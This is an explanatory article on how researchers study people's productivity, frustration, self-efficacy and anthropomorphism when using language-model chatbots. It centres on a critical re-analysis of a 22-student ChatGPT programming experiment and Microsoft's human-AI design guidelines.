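# Human-AI interaction studies with language models: what they have found about productivity, frustration and anthropomorphism

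## How experiments with people and chatbots work, and what they measure

Research on human-AI interaction studies how working or talking with an AI system affects people. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of it has dealt with large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to produce language in reply to a prompt, and with the chatbots that companies build on them. Psychologists, economists and software researchers study whether people finish their work sooner with a chatbot, whether using one changes their confidence in their own ability, what annoys them, and how far they treat the program as a person. Most of the methods are older than chatbots. Random assignment and rating scales have long been used in medicine and psychology, and the most common workload questionnaire comes from NASA. Chatbots are unusual to study because they can answer the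 same question differently at different times, and their makers can alter them during an experiment.

### What the model does in a study

Suppose an insurance office has 100 clerks who answer customers' letters, and researchers want to know how a chatbot would affect their work. If the clerks draft their letters with the chatbot, the chatbot is what is being tested. The researchers might also use a language model to grade the letters or interview the clerks. The model is then a measuring instrument, and its mistakes are measurement errors. Or they might leave the clerks out and prompt a model to answer as a 45-year-old claims clerk would, which makes the model a simulated participant. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes how researchers vary the age, education or personality in such prompts to produce a pool of virtual subjects, or "silicon samples".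 Researchers disagree about how closely these resemble real people.

Researchers need to check a measuring instrument, such as a language model that rates text, against human judgement before they rely on it. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite a test in which Llama-2, a model from 2023, judged the quality of software requirements. It agreed moderately with human experts on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones.

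One study can use models in all these roles. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots from 2024 for human-like behaviour, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have had a childhood. A model played the user in 960 conversations with each chatbot, and three other models labelled the replies. The researchers then had 1,101 people talk to either a highly or a minimally human-like version of a chatbot, to check whether the behaviours the models had counted matched what real users perceive, and they largely did.

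The way participants reach a chatbot affects how much control researchers have over the conversation. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) describes a range of set-ups. In the simplest, researchers send participants to a public chatbot and have little control over what happens before they return. If researchers embed a chatbot in the survey page, they can keep the model and its instructions constant, record every message, and give the chatbot a role that once needed a trained actor. Some experiments on human traits in chatbots use no language model at all. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a researcher in another room typed the chatbot's lines from a script. With this method, researchers control the wording completely but learn little about how an LLM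 would have handled an unexpected question.

### Designs, and what they can show about cause

The simplest design compares two groups. For example, researchers randomly assign 50 clerks to use a chatbot and another 50, the control group, to work as before. Random assignment makes the groups about equal in typing speed and years of service, so the researchers can attribute any difference too large for chance to the chatbot. If the clerks chose for themselves, the faster and more curious ones might all pick the chatbot. In one experiment with this between-groups design, students did software tasks with or without ChatGPT.

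Comparing groups also keeps one answer from influencing another. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, compared people's predictions about AI with what people actually do. Someone who has just said they would not use AI may avoid it to stay consistent, so the researchers took predictions from one sample and behaviour from another. They can therefore estimate how far people misjudge on average, but cannot identify which people do.

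The alternative is to compare each clerk's work with and without the chatbot, tossing a coin for each letter to decide whether they can use it. This removes differences between clerks from the comparison, so the study needs far fewer people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Listing the tasks first was important because AI could otherwise have changed what counted as a task.

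A weakness of this design is that people change as they use the chatbot. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, split a tool's effect into parts, which the clerks can illustrate. Suppose a clerk who has never had the chatbot needs 20 minutes to write a letter, a first-time user needs 19, and a practised user needs 17. The immediate effect is a saving of one minute, and the habituation effect adds two. The global effect is the total saving of three minutes, which an employer would see after giving the chatbot to everyone. Now suppose practised users are out of practice at writing unaided and need 22 minutes when the chatbot is down. Wang and Baiocchi call this change from 20 to 22 minutes a skilling effect. A trial that switches the chatbot on and off for the same clerks would compare 22 minutes with 17 and report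 a saving of five minutes, which overstates the global effect by two minutes.

They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. They propose giving some people the tool throughout the trial, never giving it to others, and starting or stopping access at staggered times for the rest. Their formal treatment covers tools that recommend a single decision, which excludes most uses of a chatbot, but experiments with chatbots have the same problem.

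Either comparison can be made in a laboratory or at work. In the laboratory all the clerks get the same ten letters, which makes the comparison clean but somewhat artificial. Becker and colleagues criticise an earlier coding experiment as artificial because its participants built a very basic web server, a task that is unlike most programming and probably close to much of what the models had seen in training. A field experiment randomises real work instead, but workers may avoid a condition they dislike. When METR (2026) set out to repeat its trial with newer tools, more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Randomisation cannot correct for this, because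 it balances only the people and tasks that enter the study. METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low.

In a vignette study, participants read a short description of a chatbot and judge it without using it. Researchers can still randomise the descriptions, for example by giving the chatbot a name in half of them, and so establish how the name affects readers' opinions. This does not establish how the name would affect a customer who has spent twenty minutes trying to cancel an insurance policy through the chatbot.

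Surveys ask people about experience they already have, which makes cause hardest to establish with this method. In *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) questioned 82 regular users of Replika, a companion chatbot that then ran on an adapted version of GPT-3. They also gave 135 non-users a paragraph about the app and asked them to imagine using it. The users judged the relationship good for their social lives, while the non-users expected it to be harmful. The users had chosen Replika themselves, and people it harmed may well have stopped using it, so the difference doesn't show that the non-users were wrong. In both groups, people who saw the chatbot as more conscious and human-like also saw more benefit in it, but the survey can't show whether one of these views leads to the other or whether something else, such as loneliness, causes both.

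### How researchers measure the outcomes

Productivity is output per unit of time. In the clerks' office that could mean minutes per letter, letters per day, the share of letters without a factual error, or marks from a supervisor who does not know which letters involved the chatbot. No single one of these is enough. A clerk who sends off the first draft unread will look splendid on speed. Becker and colleagues express the effect on time as a ratio:

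S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without) − 1

If a task takes 17 minutes instead of 20, the change is −0.15, or 15 percent less time. Researchers distrust counts of output, such as lines of code or letters written, because AI can make a program longer without making it do more, and people can split one piece of work into several.

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a task themselves. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, usually before and after the work, with items such as "I can answer a complaint about a refused claim on my own", which people rate from "not at all" to "completely". A control group is essential because practice alone raises confidence. If the chatbot group rises from 60 to 66 on a 100-point scale and the control group from 60 to 65, the chatbot accounts for one point. If an item doesn't specify whether the chatbot is available,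 the answers may reflect confidence in the chatbot.

Researchers usually measure frustration with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s for work such as simulated flight. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) counts 522 papers that used it between 2006 and 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, their own performance, and frustration. In the original NASA manual, the frustration rating is for how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed" they felt, rather than secure, content and relaxed. In the full procedure, they also compare the scales in all 15 possible pairs and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. A scale's weight is the number of times they picked it, and the overall score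 is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by 15. Many researchers now skip the weights.

An overall workload score is a poor measure of frustration. A clerk can rate frustration at 80 and still have a moderate overall score, because letter-writing takes no physical effort. The frustration item also combines feelings that a chatbot study might want to separate, such as insecurity about one's own competence and irritation at a machine, and it refers to the whole task rather than the tool. NASA also cautioned that people tend to interpret the scales differently.

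Researchers therefore also look for signs of frustration in chat logs and behaviour. They can label complaints, swearing and requests repeated in sharper words, or have a model do it. They can also count how often people rephrase, give up or ask for a human. These signs are imperfect too, because polite people may not voice their frustration, and someone who closes the window after one reply may have got exactly what they wanted.

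Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human, is the hardest of the four to measure. Studies commonly use the Godspeed questionnaire, developed in research on robots, in which people rate how natural, conscious or lifelike a particular system seems. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) pairs it with the IDAQ, a questionnaire that measures a person's general tendency to see minds and intentions in non-human things. Without a measure of that tendency, researchers can mistake a trait of the participants for an effect of the chatbot.

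Ratings capture what people say on reflection, but many people who deny that a computer has feelings are still polite to it. Psychologists therefore distinguish between attributing human qualities deliberately (mindful or explicit) and doing so without reflection (mindless or implicit). Novozhilova and colleagues measured the mindful kind with pairs such as humanlike and machinelike, and the mindless kind by asking how likable, sociable or friendly the chatbot was. The second measure is questionable because it also includes "pleasant" and "interesting", and a person can find a website pleasant without thinking of it as a person. In *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, Lee and Hahn (2024) asked participants outright whether a scripted chatbot named Allen could think or feel pain. They also used a less direct test, a cartoon in which Allen receives an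 unwanted present and tells a white lie. Anyone who says Allen lied to spare the giver's feelings has credited it with a mind, without having to consider whether it has one.

### Effect size, confidence interval and power

Suppose the clerks in the trial average 17 minutes a letter with the chatbot and 20 without it. Whether three minutes is a lot depends partly on how much clerks differ anyway. The standard deviation measures this spread and is roughly the typical distance of one clerk from the average. If it is six minutes, the effect size, called Cohen's d, is three divided by six, or 0.5. Cohen's d has no unit, so we can use it to compare a study measured in minutes with one measured in questionnaire points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though a small effect may matter a good deal to an employer that handles a million letters a year.

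The result would have been somewhat different with another hundred clerks. The 95 percent confidence interval is the range of effects compatible with the data, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. With 50 clerks in each group, it runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 minutes saved. Researchers call this difference statistically significant because the interval excludes zero. With ten clerks in each group and the same averages, the interval would run from 2.6 minutes lost to 8.6 minutes saved. That result would be inconclusive, but people often misreport such results as showing that the tool makes no difference.

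Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, the trial with 50 clerks per group has a power of about 70 percent, and the trial with ten per group has a power of less than 20 percent. Lee and Hahn, with 137 participants, estimated their power to detect a medium effect at 81 percent when comparing two averages, but only 65 percent when analyzing two factors at once.

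### Why reports and behaviour can part

The programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial, which used AI tools from early 2025, expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterward believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The times they logged for each task, mostly while recording their screens, were 19 percent longer with AI than without. In METR's later trial, which began in August 2025, programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR considers even that a weak signal because some programmers stayed out of the trial and some tasks were not submitted to it. The slowdown may well be gone, but the gap between the programmers' impressions and their logged times is a separate finding, and other studies have found similar gaps.

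Yu and colleagues found that people overestimated how much time AI would save them on small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. They expected to save 55.7 seconds on average but saved 7.5, which was not distinguishable from zero. They predicted their unaided times well, but guessed that the tasks would take 43 seconds with AI when they actually took 86. More than half of that time was spent writing the prompt, and one plausible explanation is that people forget to count the typing. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports that an AI label on a simple mouse task raised the performance people expected but did not change their results.

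Behavioural measures are not always more accurate than self-reports. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) cites a study of a Norwegian public-sector IT organisation whose staff felt more productive with AI coding assistants, although activity in 703 code repositories over two years showed no significant rise. The staff may have been mistaken, but the study measured activity by counting code changes and lines, and such counts can miss a real improvement or show one that didn't happen. Questionnaires can also lose information through their wording. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, points out that someone who disagrees with a positively worded item may have noticed no change or may have got slower. Reports of frustration or self-efficacy can't be checked by timing people, because they are about what people feel and believe.

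Even a sound measurement holds for particular conditions, including the model, the task and the user. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, point out that "ChatGPT" refers to several models, each with several versions, and that the same model can behave differently on the web page and through the programming interface, where the hidden instructions differ. They ask researchers to report the exact version, the settings and the full prompt. On the easier half of Yu and colleagues' tasks, people with AI were ten seconds slower than people without it. Becker and colleagues' programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average and needed little help finding their way around, whereas earlier studies mostly found that AI tools helped less experienced workers more.

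## Students using ChatGPT for software tasks, and the design guidelines it broke

One of the oldest published rules for designing computer interfaces is that a program should behave consistently. Software built on AI often can't follow it. A phone keyboard may suggest different words after an update, and a search engine may give two people different results for the same query. Companies and researchers have therefore written separate rules for AI. Choudhuri, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are We?*, used a set of 18 from Microsoft to explain why students who did software tasks with ChatGPT were more frustrated than students who did them without it. Their experiment had only 22 participants, and the explanation goes well beyond the data.

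### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) started with 168 recommendations from industry guidance, articles for designers and two decades of academic papers. They grouped these into 35 concepts and dropped those that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), too specific to one kind of system, or not really about AI. Eleven members of the team then looked for examples of the remaining 20 in 13 products. They merged overlapping rules and cut those that hardly anyone could observe in an interface. For example, advice to fall back on a human where appropriate became part of Guideline 10, on what a system should do when it is unsure.

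Forty-nine people who worked in or studied interface design tested the resulting 18 guidelines by each looking for cases in which a familiar product followed or broke them. The 20 products included navigation apps, music services and voice assistants. The participants found 313 cases of a product following a guideline and 277 of a product breaking one. Products often broke Guideline 2 (make clear how often the system may be wrong) and Guideline 11 (make clear why it did what it did), so these failings were common years before ChatGPT.

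The participants also confused Guideline 1, on what a system can do, with Guideline 2 in five cases and with Guideline 11 in eight. Amershi and colleagues reworded all three, but five of the eleven experts who checked the new wording still found it somewhat hard to tell Guideline 1 from Guideline 2. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a web page for designers, presents all 18 guidelines with a library of examples and a workbook for deciding which to apply first.

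### The vignette test

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) studied how much each guideline matters to ordinary users. They ran a separate experiment for each guideline, using pairs of vignettes about invented office software. For Guideline 1, both vignettes described a slide editor that coaches people as they rehearse a talk. In one, users learn from the coach that it will comment on their speaking speed, filler words and swearing. In the other, they learn only that it will improve their presentation style.

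About 72 paid online workers in the United States took part in each experiment. They read both vignettes in random order, rated each product on seven-point scales, including trust and feeling in control, and chose the one they would rather use. Half read that both products worked well most of the time, and the other half read that they worked well only sometimes. Two of the 18 experiments failed because participants did not notice the intended difference. In the other 16 experiments, 1,043 people passed the attention checks, and 87 percent of them preferred the product that followed the guideline.

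| Stage | Guideline | What the system should do | Readers who preferred the product that did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1 | Make clear what it can do | 86% |
| | 2 | Make clear how often it may be wrong | Experiment failed |
| During use | 3 | Choose a suitable moment to act or interrupt | 81% |
| | 4 | Show information that fits the current task | 61% |
| | 5 | Behave as users' social norms lead them to expect | 74% |
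| | 6 | Avoid reinforcing unfair stereotypes | 94% |
| When wrong | 7 | Be easy to call up | 97% |
| | 8 | Be easy to dismiss | 92% |
| | 9 | Be easy to correct | 93% |
| | 10 | Ask, or do less, when unsure what the user wants | 94% |
| | 11 | Let users find out why it did something | 98% |
| Over time | 12 | Remember recent interactions | 87% |
| | 13 | Learn from the user's behaviour | 82% |
| | 14 | Change cautiously | 81% |
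| | 15 | Let users give feedback on particular results | 91% |
| | 16 | Show how users' actions will affect it later | Experiment failed |
| | 17 | Offer overall settings for what it monitors and does | 89% |
| | 18 | Tell users when its abilities change | 90% |

The experiments used different products, so these percentages can't be used to rank the guidelines. The ratings better show how much each guideline changed people's views. Li and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from whether the product followed or broke the guideline. Guideline 9 accounted for about 32 percent of the variation in feeling in control and 20 percent in trust. Guideline 10 accounted for 20 percent in feeling in control, and Guideline 11 for 14 percent in trust. The effects of Guideline 1 were barely measurable and none was statistically significant, although most readers preferred the product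 that followed it.

The experiment on Guideline 2 failed because the vignettes differed by only one word. One slide editor offered designs "you might like", and the other offered designs "you will like". Of the 60 people who passed the attention check, 22 could not tell the vignettes apart, and another 20 noticed the different word but did not connect it with how well the product would work. Most users would therefore miss a warning that relied on the word "might".

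These experiments measure whether people like the idea of a feature. The product that followed the guideline often had something extra, such as an explanation button, which people had little reason to reject because they could ignore it. More people chose the other product when they could see a drawback. For Guideline 4, one word processor explained acronyms using the meanings common at the reader's workplace, and the other always showed a standard dictionary list. The dictionary list got 39 percent of the votes, partly because some readers did not want software to narrow their options or look through their data. For Guideline 11, telling readers that an explanation was available raised trust even though they never saw one. This worried Li and colleagues because other research has found that explanations can lead people to rely on AI too much. None of the products was a chatbot, and the data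 predate ChatGPT.

Averages can also hide differences between users. Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, reanalysed the answers of 1,016 of these people, using a questionnaire on how they approach technology. In the experiment on Guideline 11, both cautious and risk-tolerant readers felt more in control when the product offered an explanation. Of those who did not feel in control without one, 61 percent were cautious. In the experiment on Guideline 7, however, when the product had no button to call up its AI feature, cautious readers felt more in control than risk-tolerant readers did. Each group had only about 30 people, and the study covered five traits across 16 experiments, so any single difference needs repeating before designers rely on it.

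### Later guidelines for generative AI and agents

Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* that the 2019 guidelines only partly fit generative AI. Designers struggle to make clear what a system can do (Guideline 1) if its makers are still discovering new abilities. An explanation (Guideline 11) may also matter less to someone who only wants a good picture or paragraph and can judge the result by eye. The point about explanations seems weaker for a student with a broken program, who may need to know why a fix should work.

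"Design Principles for Generative AI Applications" proposes six principles, each with four strategies. Three cover responsible design, users' understanding of the system, and appropriate trust, which were already concerns with older AI. The other three deal with features of generative AI: the same prompt can produce different outputs, users help to shape the result, and the result may be flawed. Designers can respond by showing several outputs side by side or helping users write prompts. They can also slow users down at important decisions so that they check the output, which could make a system safer but more annoying. Eighteen practitioners tried out the principles on nine products, including ChatGPT, and two product teams used them in their own work. These trials tested whether designers can apply the principles but did not measure whether users are better off.

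More recent guidelines cover AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with less supervision. *ADEPTS* (2025) links six principles to abilities that users can see, graded in tiers that could be used in benchmarks. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, derived 14 principles from 106 research papers and kept the four stages of the 2019 guidelines. Under these principles, users can take back control at any point, agents avoid encouraging unhealthy dependence, and both help to recover from misunderstandings. They also advise designers to put consistency before accuracy, because people can learn to work around predictable errors but not random ones. They applied the principles to nine agents to show that designers can use them, but again this did not test the principles' effect on users.

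### The experiment with 22 students

Choudhuri and colleagues recruited undergraduates from software engineering courses. Twenty-four came to the laboratory, but the researchers lost two students' data because of faulty machines. They randomly assigned 11 of the remaining 22 to use only ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and the other 11 to use any online resource except generative AI. They kept the groups similar in gender and year of study. The sessions ran from 15 May to 2 June 2023.

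The students all worked on the same small Python program, which the researchers had deliberately made untidy. They first had 20 minutes to repair three functions. One was supposed to recognise palindromes, but the researchers had reversed its logic. Another looked up the weather through a specialised library from NOAA, the US weather agency, but passed latitude and longitude to a command that expected a postal code. The third was meant to collect the visible elements of a web page. The students then had ten minutes to remove "code smells", signs of poor style, such as unused imports, in code that may still run. In the last ten minutes, they submitted their changes through GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

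The researchers had planned to measure speed as well as correctness, but every student used all the time allowed, so productivity in this study means correctness only. Two researchers scored the code with a rubric, without knowing which group each solution came from. The students rated their self-efficacy before and after the tasks, and their workload afterward on the NASA-TLX.

Choudhuri and colleagues found that ChatGPT did not significantly reduce workload or raise productivity or self-efficacy, though they had expected it to. The median correctness score was 4 in both groups. The median frustration rating was 14 with ChatGPT and 9 without it. These ratings seem to be from the 20-step paper form of the questionnaire, which would make them about 70 and 45 on the 0-to-100 scale.

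### Working out the effect size

The researchers compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which uses the order of the ratings and makes no assumption that they follow a bell curve. To see how it works, we can pair every ChatGPT student with every student in the control group, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 pairs. The statistic U is the number of pairs in which the ChatGPT student gave the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. For frustration, U was 101. The effect size, called Cliff's delta, is:

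δ = 2U ÷ (n₁ × n₂) − 1 = (2 × 101) ÷ (11 × 11) − 1 = 0.67

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Delta is 0 if neither group tends to give higher ratings, and 1 if every ChatGPT student gave a higher rating than every control student. Of the 121 possible pairs of one student from each group, the ChatGPT student is more frustrated in 101, or 83.5 percent, and the control student in the other 16.5 percent. Delta is the difference between these shares, 0.67. It measures how often one student's rating exceeds another's, not by how much, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT users were 67 percent more frustrated. If the ratings did follow a bell curve, a delta of 0.67 would correspond to a Cohen's d of about 1.4, which is very large.

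| Measure | Median with ChatGPT | Median without | Cliff's delta | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 15 | 14 | −0.22 | 0.388 |
| Physical demand | 1 | 3 | −0.15 | 0.557 |
| Time pressure | 15 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.817 |
| Performance | 9 | 12 | −0.25 | 0.339 |
| Effort | 14 | 14 | −0.25 | 0.337 |
| Frustration | 14 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.008 |
| Correctness: repairing functions | 1 | 2 | −0.34 | 0.160 |
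| Correctness: removing code smells | 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.078 |
| Correctness: submitting changes | 2 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.303 |
| Correctness: overall | 4 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.507 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if ChatGPT had no effect. Only frustration has a p-value below the usual limit of 0.05. Choudhuri and colleagues report slightly higher mental demand with ChatGPT because the median was 15, compared with 14 for the control group. But the negative delta means that when every ChatGPT student is paired with every control student, the control student more often gave the higher rating. Choudhuri and colleagues also take the performance ratings to mean that ChatGPT users felt they had done worse. On NASA's original form, a low number on that scale means a good performance, so if the study kept those labels, the ChatGPT users felt they had done slightly better.

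ChatGPT users did somewhat worse at repairing the functions and somewhat better at removing code smells. Neither difference was significant, but the pattern is plausible because the text that models learn from contains a lot of advice on code style and probably little about a specialised weather library.

The students' self-efficacy ratings followed the same pattern. With ChatGPT, they became less confident about understanding Python code and more confident about removing code smells, but the total score did not change significantly in either group (p = 0.214 with ChatGPT and 0.7 without). Testing each group separately is weaker than comparing the two changes directly. Five students were positive about continuing to use ChatGPT for software engineering, five were negative and one was undecided.

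### How far the frustration result can be trusted

With 11 students in each group, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 1.25 standard deviations, and only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a medium one. The results for correctness and self-efficacy are therefore inconclusive. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for overall correctness runs from a delta of −0.3 to 0.6, so ChatGPT could have made the students moderately worse or a good deal better. The earlier experiments that Choudhuri and colleagues cite also had mixed results. In one, school-age learners who used Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, improved their coding more than those who did not. In another, AI tools improved neither speed nor accuracy. Larger trials have since measured productivity more precisely.

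Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. In groups of this size, a difference is significant only if delta is at least about 0.5, so any smaller true effect would have gone unreported or appeared larger than it was. The rough confidence interval for frustration runs from 0.2 to 0.9, so the true effect could be small, or so large that nearly every ChatGPT user would be more frustrated than nearly everyone else.

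The number of tests is another problem. If researchers run ten independent tests on groups that do not differ, they have a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests. For the six workload scales the limit becomes 0.0083, and the frustration result, at 0.008, is just below it. For all ten tests in the table the limit is 0.005, and the result is no longer significant. Correcting for ten tests is arguably too strict, because the overall score is made up of the three task scores. But the researchers had predicted lower workload with ChatGPT and had not singled out frustration in advance, so the result was unexpected and needs to be replicated.

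The ChatGPT users also answered questions about their tool, while the control group answered none about search engines or programming forums. Before each task, the ChatGPT users said how much useful information they expected from it. Afterward, they said what it had provided, why they thought it had behaved that way and how far they had changed its answers. This method, After-Action Review for AI, comes from military debriefing, and earlier research had found that it helps people notice an AI's faults. Students in trial sessions had found a longer version of the review tiring. The researchers excluded the review from task times, but it may still have made the ChatGPT users more tired and more aware of what had gone wrong.

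The researchers also told these students that ChatGPT's aim was to give them correct and unambiguous information. Before the first task, six of the 11 expected it to provide everything they needed, and afterward all 11 said it had provided only some of what they needed. Choudhuri and colleagues believe this disappointment increased frustration. They may well be right, but what they told the students about ChatGPT could have raised the expectations.

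The difference in resources may matter most. Students in the control group could read the weather library's documentation, while the ChatGPT users had to ask a chatbot that, as one of them noticed, had no access to it. Outside a laboratory, most students would have given up on the chatbot and searched the web. The experiment therefore compares students who could use only ChatGPT with students who could use anything except generative AI, and being limited to ChatGPT probably caused some of the frustration.

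### From broken guidelines to faults and consequences

At the end of the session, the ChatGPT users rated statements based on 16 of Microsoft's guidelines. The researchers left out Guideline 3 because ChatGPT does nothing until someone writes to it, and Guideline 18 because ChatGPT had no major update during the study. For each of five guidelines, more than half of the 11 users reported a violation. All 11 said ChatGPT did not make clear how well it could do tasks (Guideline 2) and did not limit its answers when uncertain (Guideline 10). Eight said it did not make clear why it gave its answers (Guideline 11). Six said it did not make clear what it could do (Guideline 1), and six said it was hard to correct (Guideline 9).

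Three of the researchers then read the answers to the review questions and sorted ChatGPT's faults into five groups. Eight students described incomplete help and eight described wrong guidance. Six said ChatGPT did not understand their problem, three said it had little to offer on specialised topics, and three said it hallucinated, or made things up. One fault could lead to another, as when a student could not get the web page function to work. ChatGPT failed to notice that the program lacked some imports and kept telling the student to check the drivers.

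The researchers also found seven consequences for the students. Some were unsure whether an answer was correct, or how to apply it. Some decided that ChatGPT was not much help, and two doubted themselves. Students relied on what they already knew, used only the parts of an answer that looked right, or rewrote the answer.

One student, whom the paper calls PT-2, reported violations of all five guidelines, along with incomplete help and wrong guidance. PT-2 found ChatGPT's suggestions about the weather library confusing, and its correction to the palindrome function was not obvious. PT-2 did not know how to apply the advice and began to wonder whether the question was at fault: "I also may have asked something wrong?" PT-2 also doubted that the information was fully correct and decided to use only parts of it.

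Choudhuri and colleagues call the guideline violations the root cause of the faults. They attribute poor advice on specialised topics, failure to understand problems and incomplete help to violations of Guidelines 1 and 2, arguing that ChatGPT had not set the right expectations. They link hallucination and wrong guidance mainly to Guidelines 9, 10 and 11. But the experiment did not vary which guidelines ChatGPT violated. The same 11 people reported the violations, the faults and the consequences, and the researchers inferred how these were connected.

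The inference is hard to accept for Guidelines 1 and 2. A notice that ChatGPT often makes mistakes with unusual libraries would not have given GPT-4 any more information about the weather library. It might have made the same mistake less frustrating, because the student would have been prepared for it and might have given up sooner. Breaking Guideline 10 is more likely to have been a cause, since a system that replies with a question when its answer is uncertain will invent fewer answers. Even so, failing to hold back when in doubt is nearly the same thing as hallucinating.

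The paper lists the violations and faults each student reported, so we can check whether they occurred together. Every student reported violations of Guidelines 2 and 10, so these can't explain why only some students met a given fault. Four of the six students who said that ChatGPT did not make clear what it could do reported incomplete help, as did four of the other five. Only one of the eight who complained of a missing explanation reported hallucination, compared with two of the other three. Violations of Guideline 9 matched a fault more closely. All six students who found ChatGPT hard to correct reported wrong guidance, compared with two of the other five. But people discover that a chatbot is hard to correct only after it has been wrong, so the fault may have led to the complaint. With 11 students, none of these comparisons is strong evidence in either direction.

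The vignette test gives only partial support. It established cause and found sizeable effects of Guidelines 9, 10 and 11 on feeling in control or on trust, but almost none for Guideline 1. It has no result for Guideline 2, which every student said ChatGPT had broken. Li and colleagues also did not ask readers to rate their frustration, although some wrote that a product they could not correct would frustrate them. A direct test would give two groups of students the same model and change only what it tells them about its limits, or whether it asks questions when unsure.

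All five women in the ChatGPT group, but only three of the six men, said it did not explain itself. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that women more often want full information before they start a task. If eight of these 11 students were picked at random, all five women would be included about one time in eight, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Newer models and newer users

Some of the problems students reported in this study were due to the limits of GPT-4 in mid-2023. One student complained that it was "REALLY slow", and several complained that it invented details of the weather library. Current systems can look up documentation, run the code they write and check whether it works. Zhu and colleagues report that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real programming problems, rose from about 20 percent in August 2024 to over 90 percent within 18 months. They also cite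 evidence that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass such tests. Even so, a current model would very probably repair all three functions in the students' program within minutes, so we can't infer from this study how frustrating students would find ChatGPT now.

Better models may still fail to understand a student's problem. Weisz and colleagues distinguish flaws in a model's output, such as bugs, from a mismatch between what the user wants, what the prompt conveys and how the model interprets it. They expect the mismatch to remain even if the flaws disappear. PT-2 had run into both, and thought afterward that it would have been better to paste in the full error message.

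This suggests teaching people to write better prompts as well as improving the chatbot. In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines*, Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues (2025) taught prompting to 107 adults who had used ChatGPT at most once or twice. The participants asked ChatGPT to act as a teacher and explain the dangers of social media, in three conversations before a training session and three after it. In the session, each participant learned one of three sets of advice: one written for this kind of task, with rules such as setting out the steps of the conversation, one taken from published prompt patterns, and one written by ChatGPT. Every group received some training, so any improvement after it could also be due to practice. Comparing the sets of advice is more informative, although the groups were uneven, with 20, 57 and 30 people.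 The data date from October 2023 to February 2024, and the task was not programming.

Koyuturk and colleagues tested whether two people would agree that a guideline had been followed. Pairs of trained raters judged 12 prompts, and the researchers measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.85 for the advice written for the task, 0.74 for the published patterns and 0.70 for ChatGPT's own advice, but as low as 0.43 for single rules. In the student experiment, each person rated a separate set of conversations, so the results can't show how far two students would have agreed that ChatGPT had broken a guideline.

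## Measured effects on productivity

A chatbot can save an insurance clerk work by drafting a letter the clerk could have written unaided. It can also supply knowledge the clerk lacks, such as the rules for an unusual policy. But the clerk has to describe the task, wait for the draft, check it and fix any mistakes. For the students who asked ChatGPT about a specialised weather library, this extra work probably offset much of the work the drafts saved.

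### When a chatbot saves time

The independent researcher Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, sets out these costs as a sum. Slightly simplified, the average time for a task with AI is:

T = P + L + V + (q × s × R)

P is the time spent writing the prompt, L the time spent waiting for the draft, and V the time spent checking it. A share q of the drafts contains a mistake, the worker finds a share s of those mistakes, and each repair takes R minutes. The chatbot saves time if T, the total time the task takes with it, is less than the time the task takes without it.

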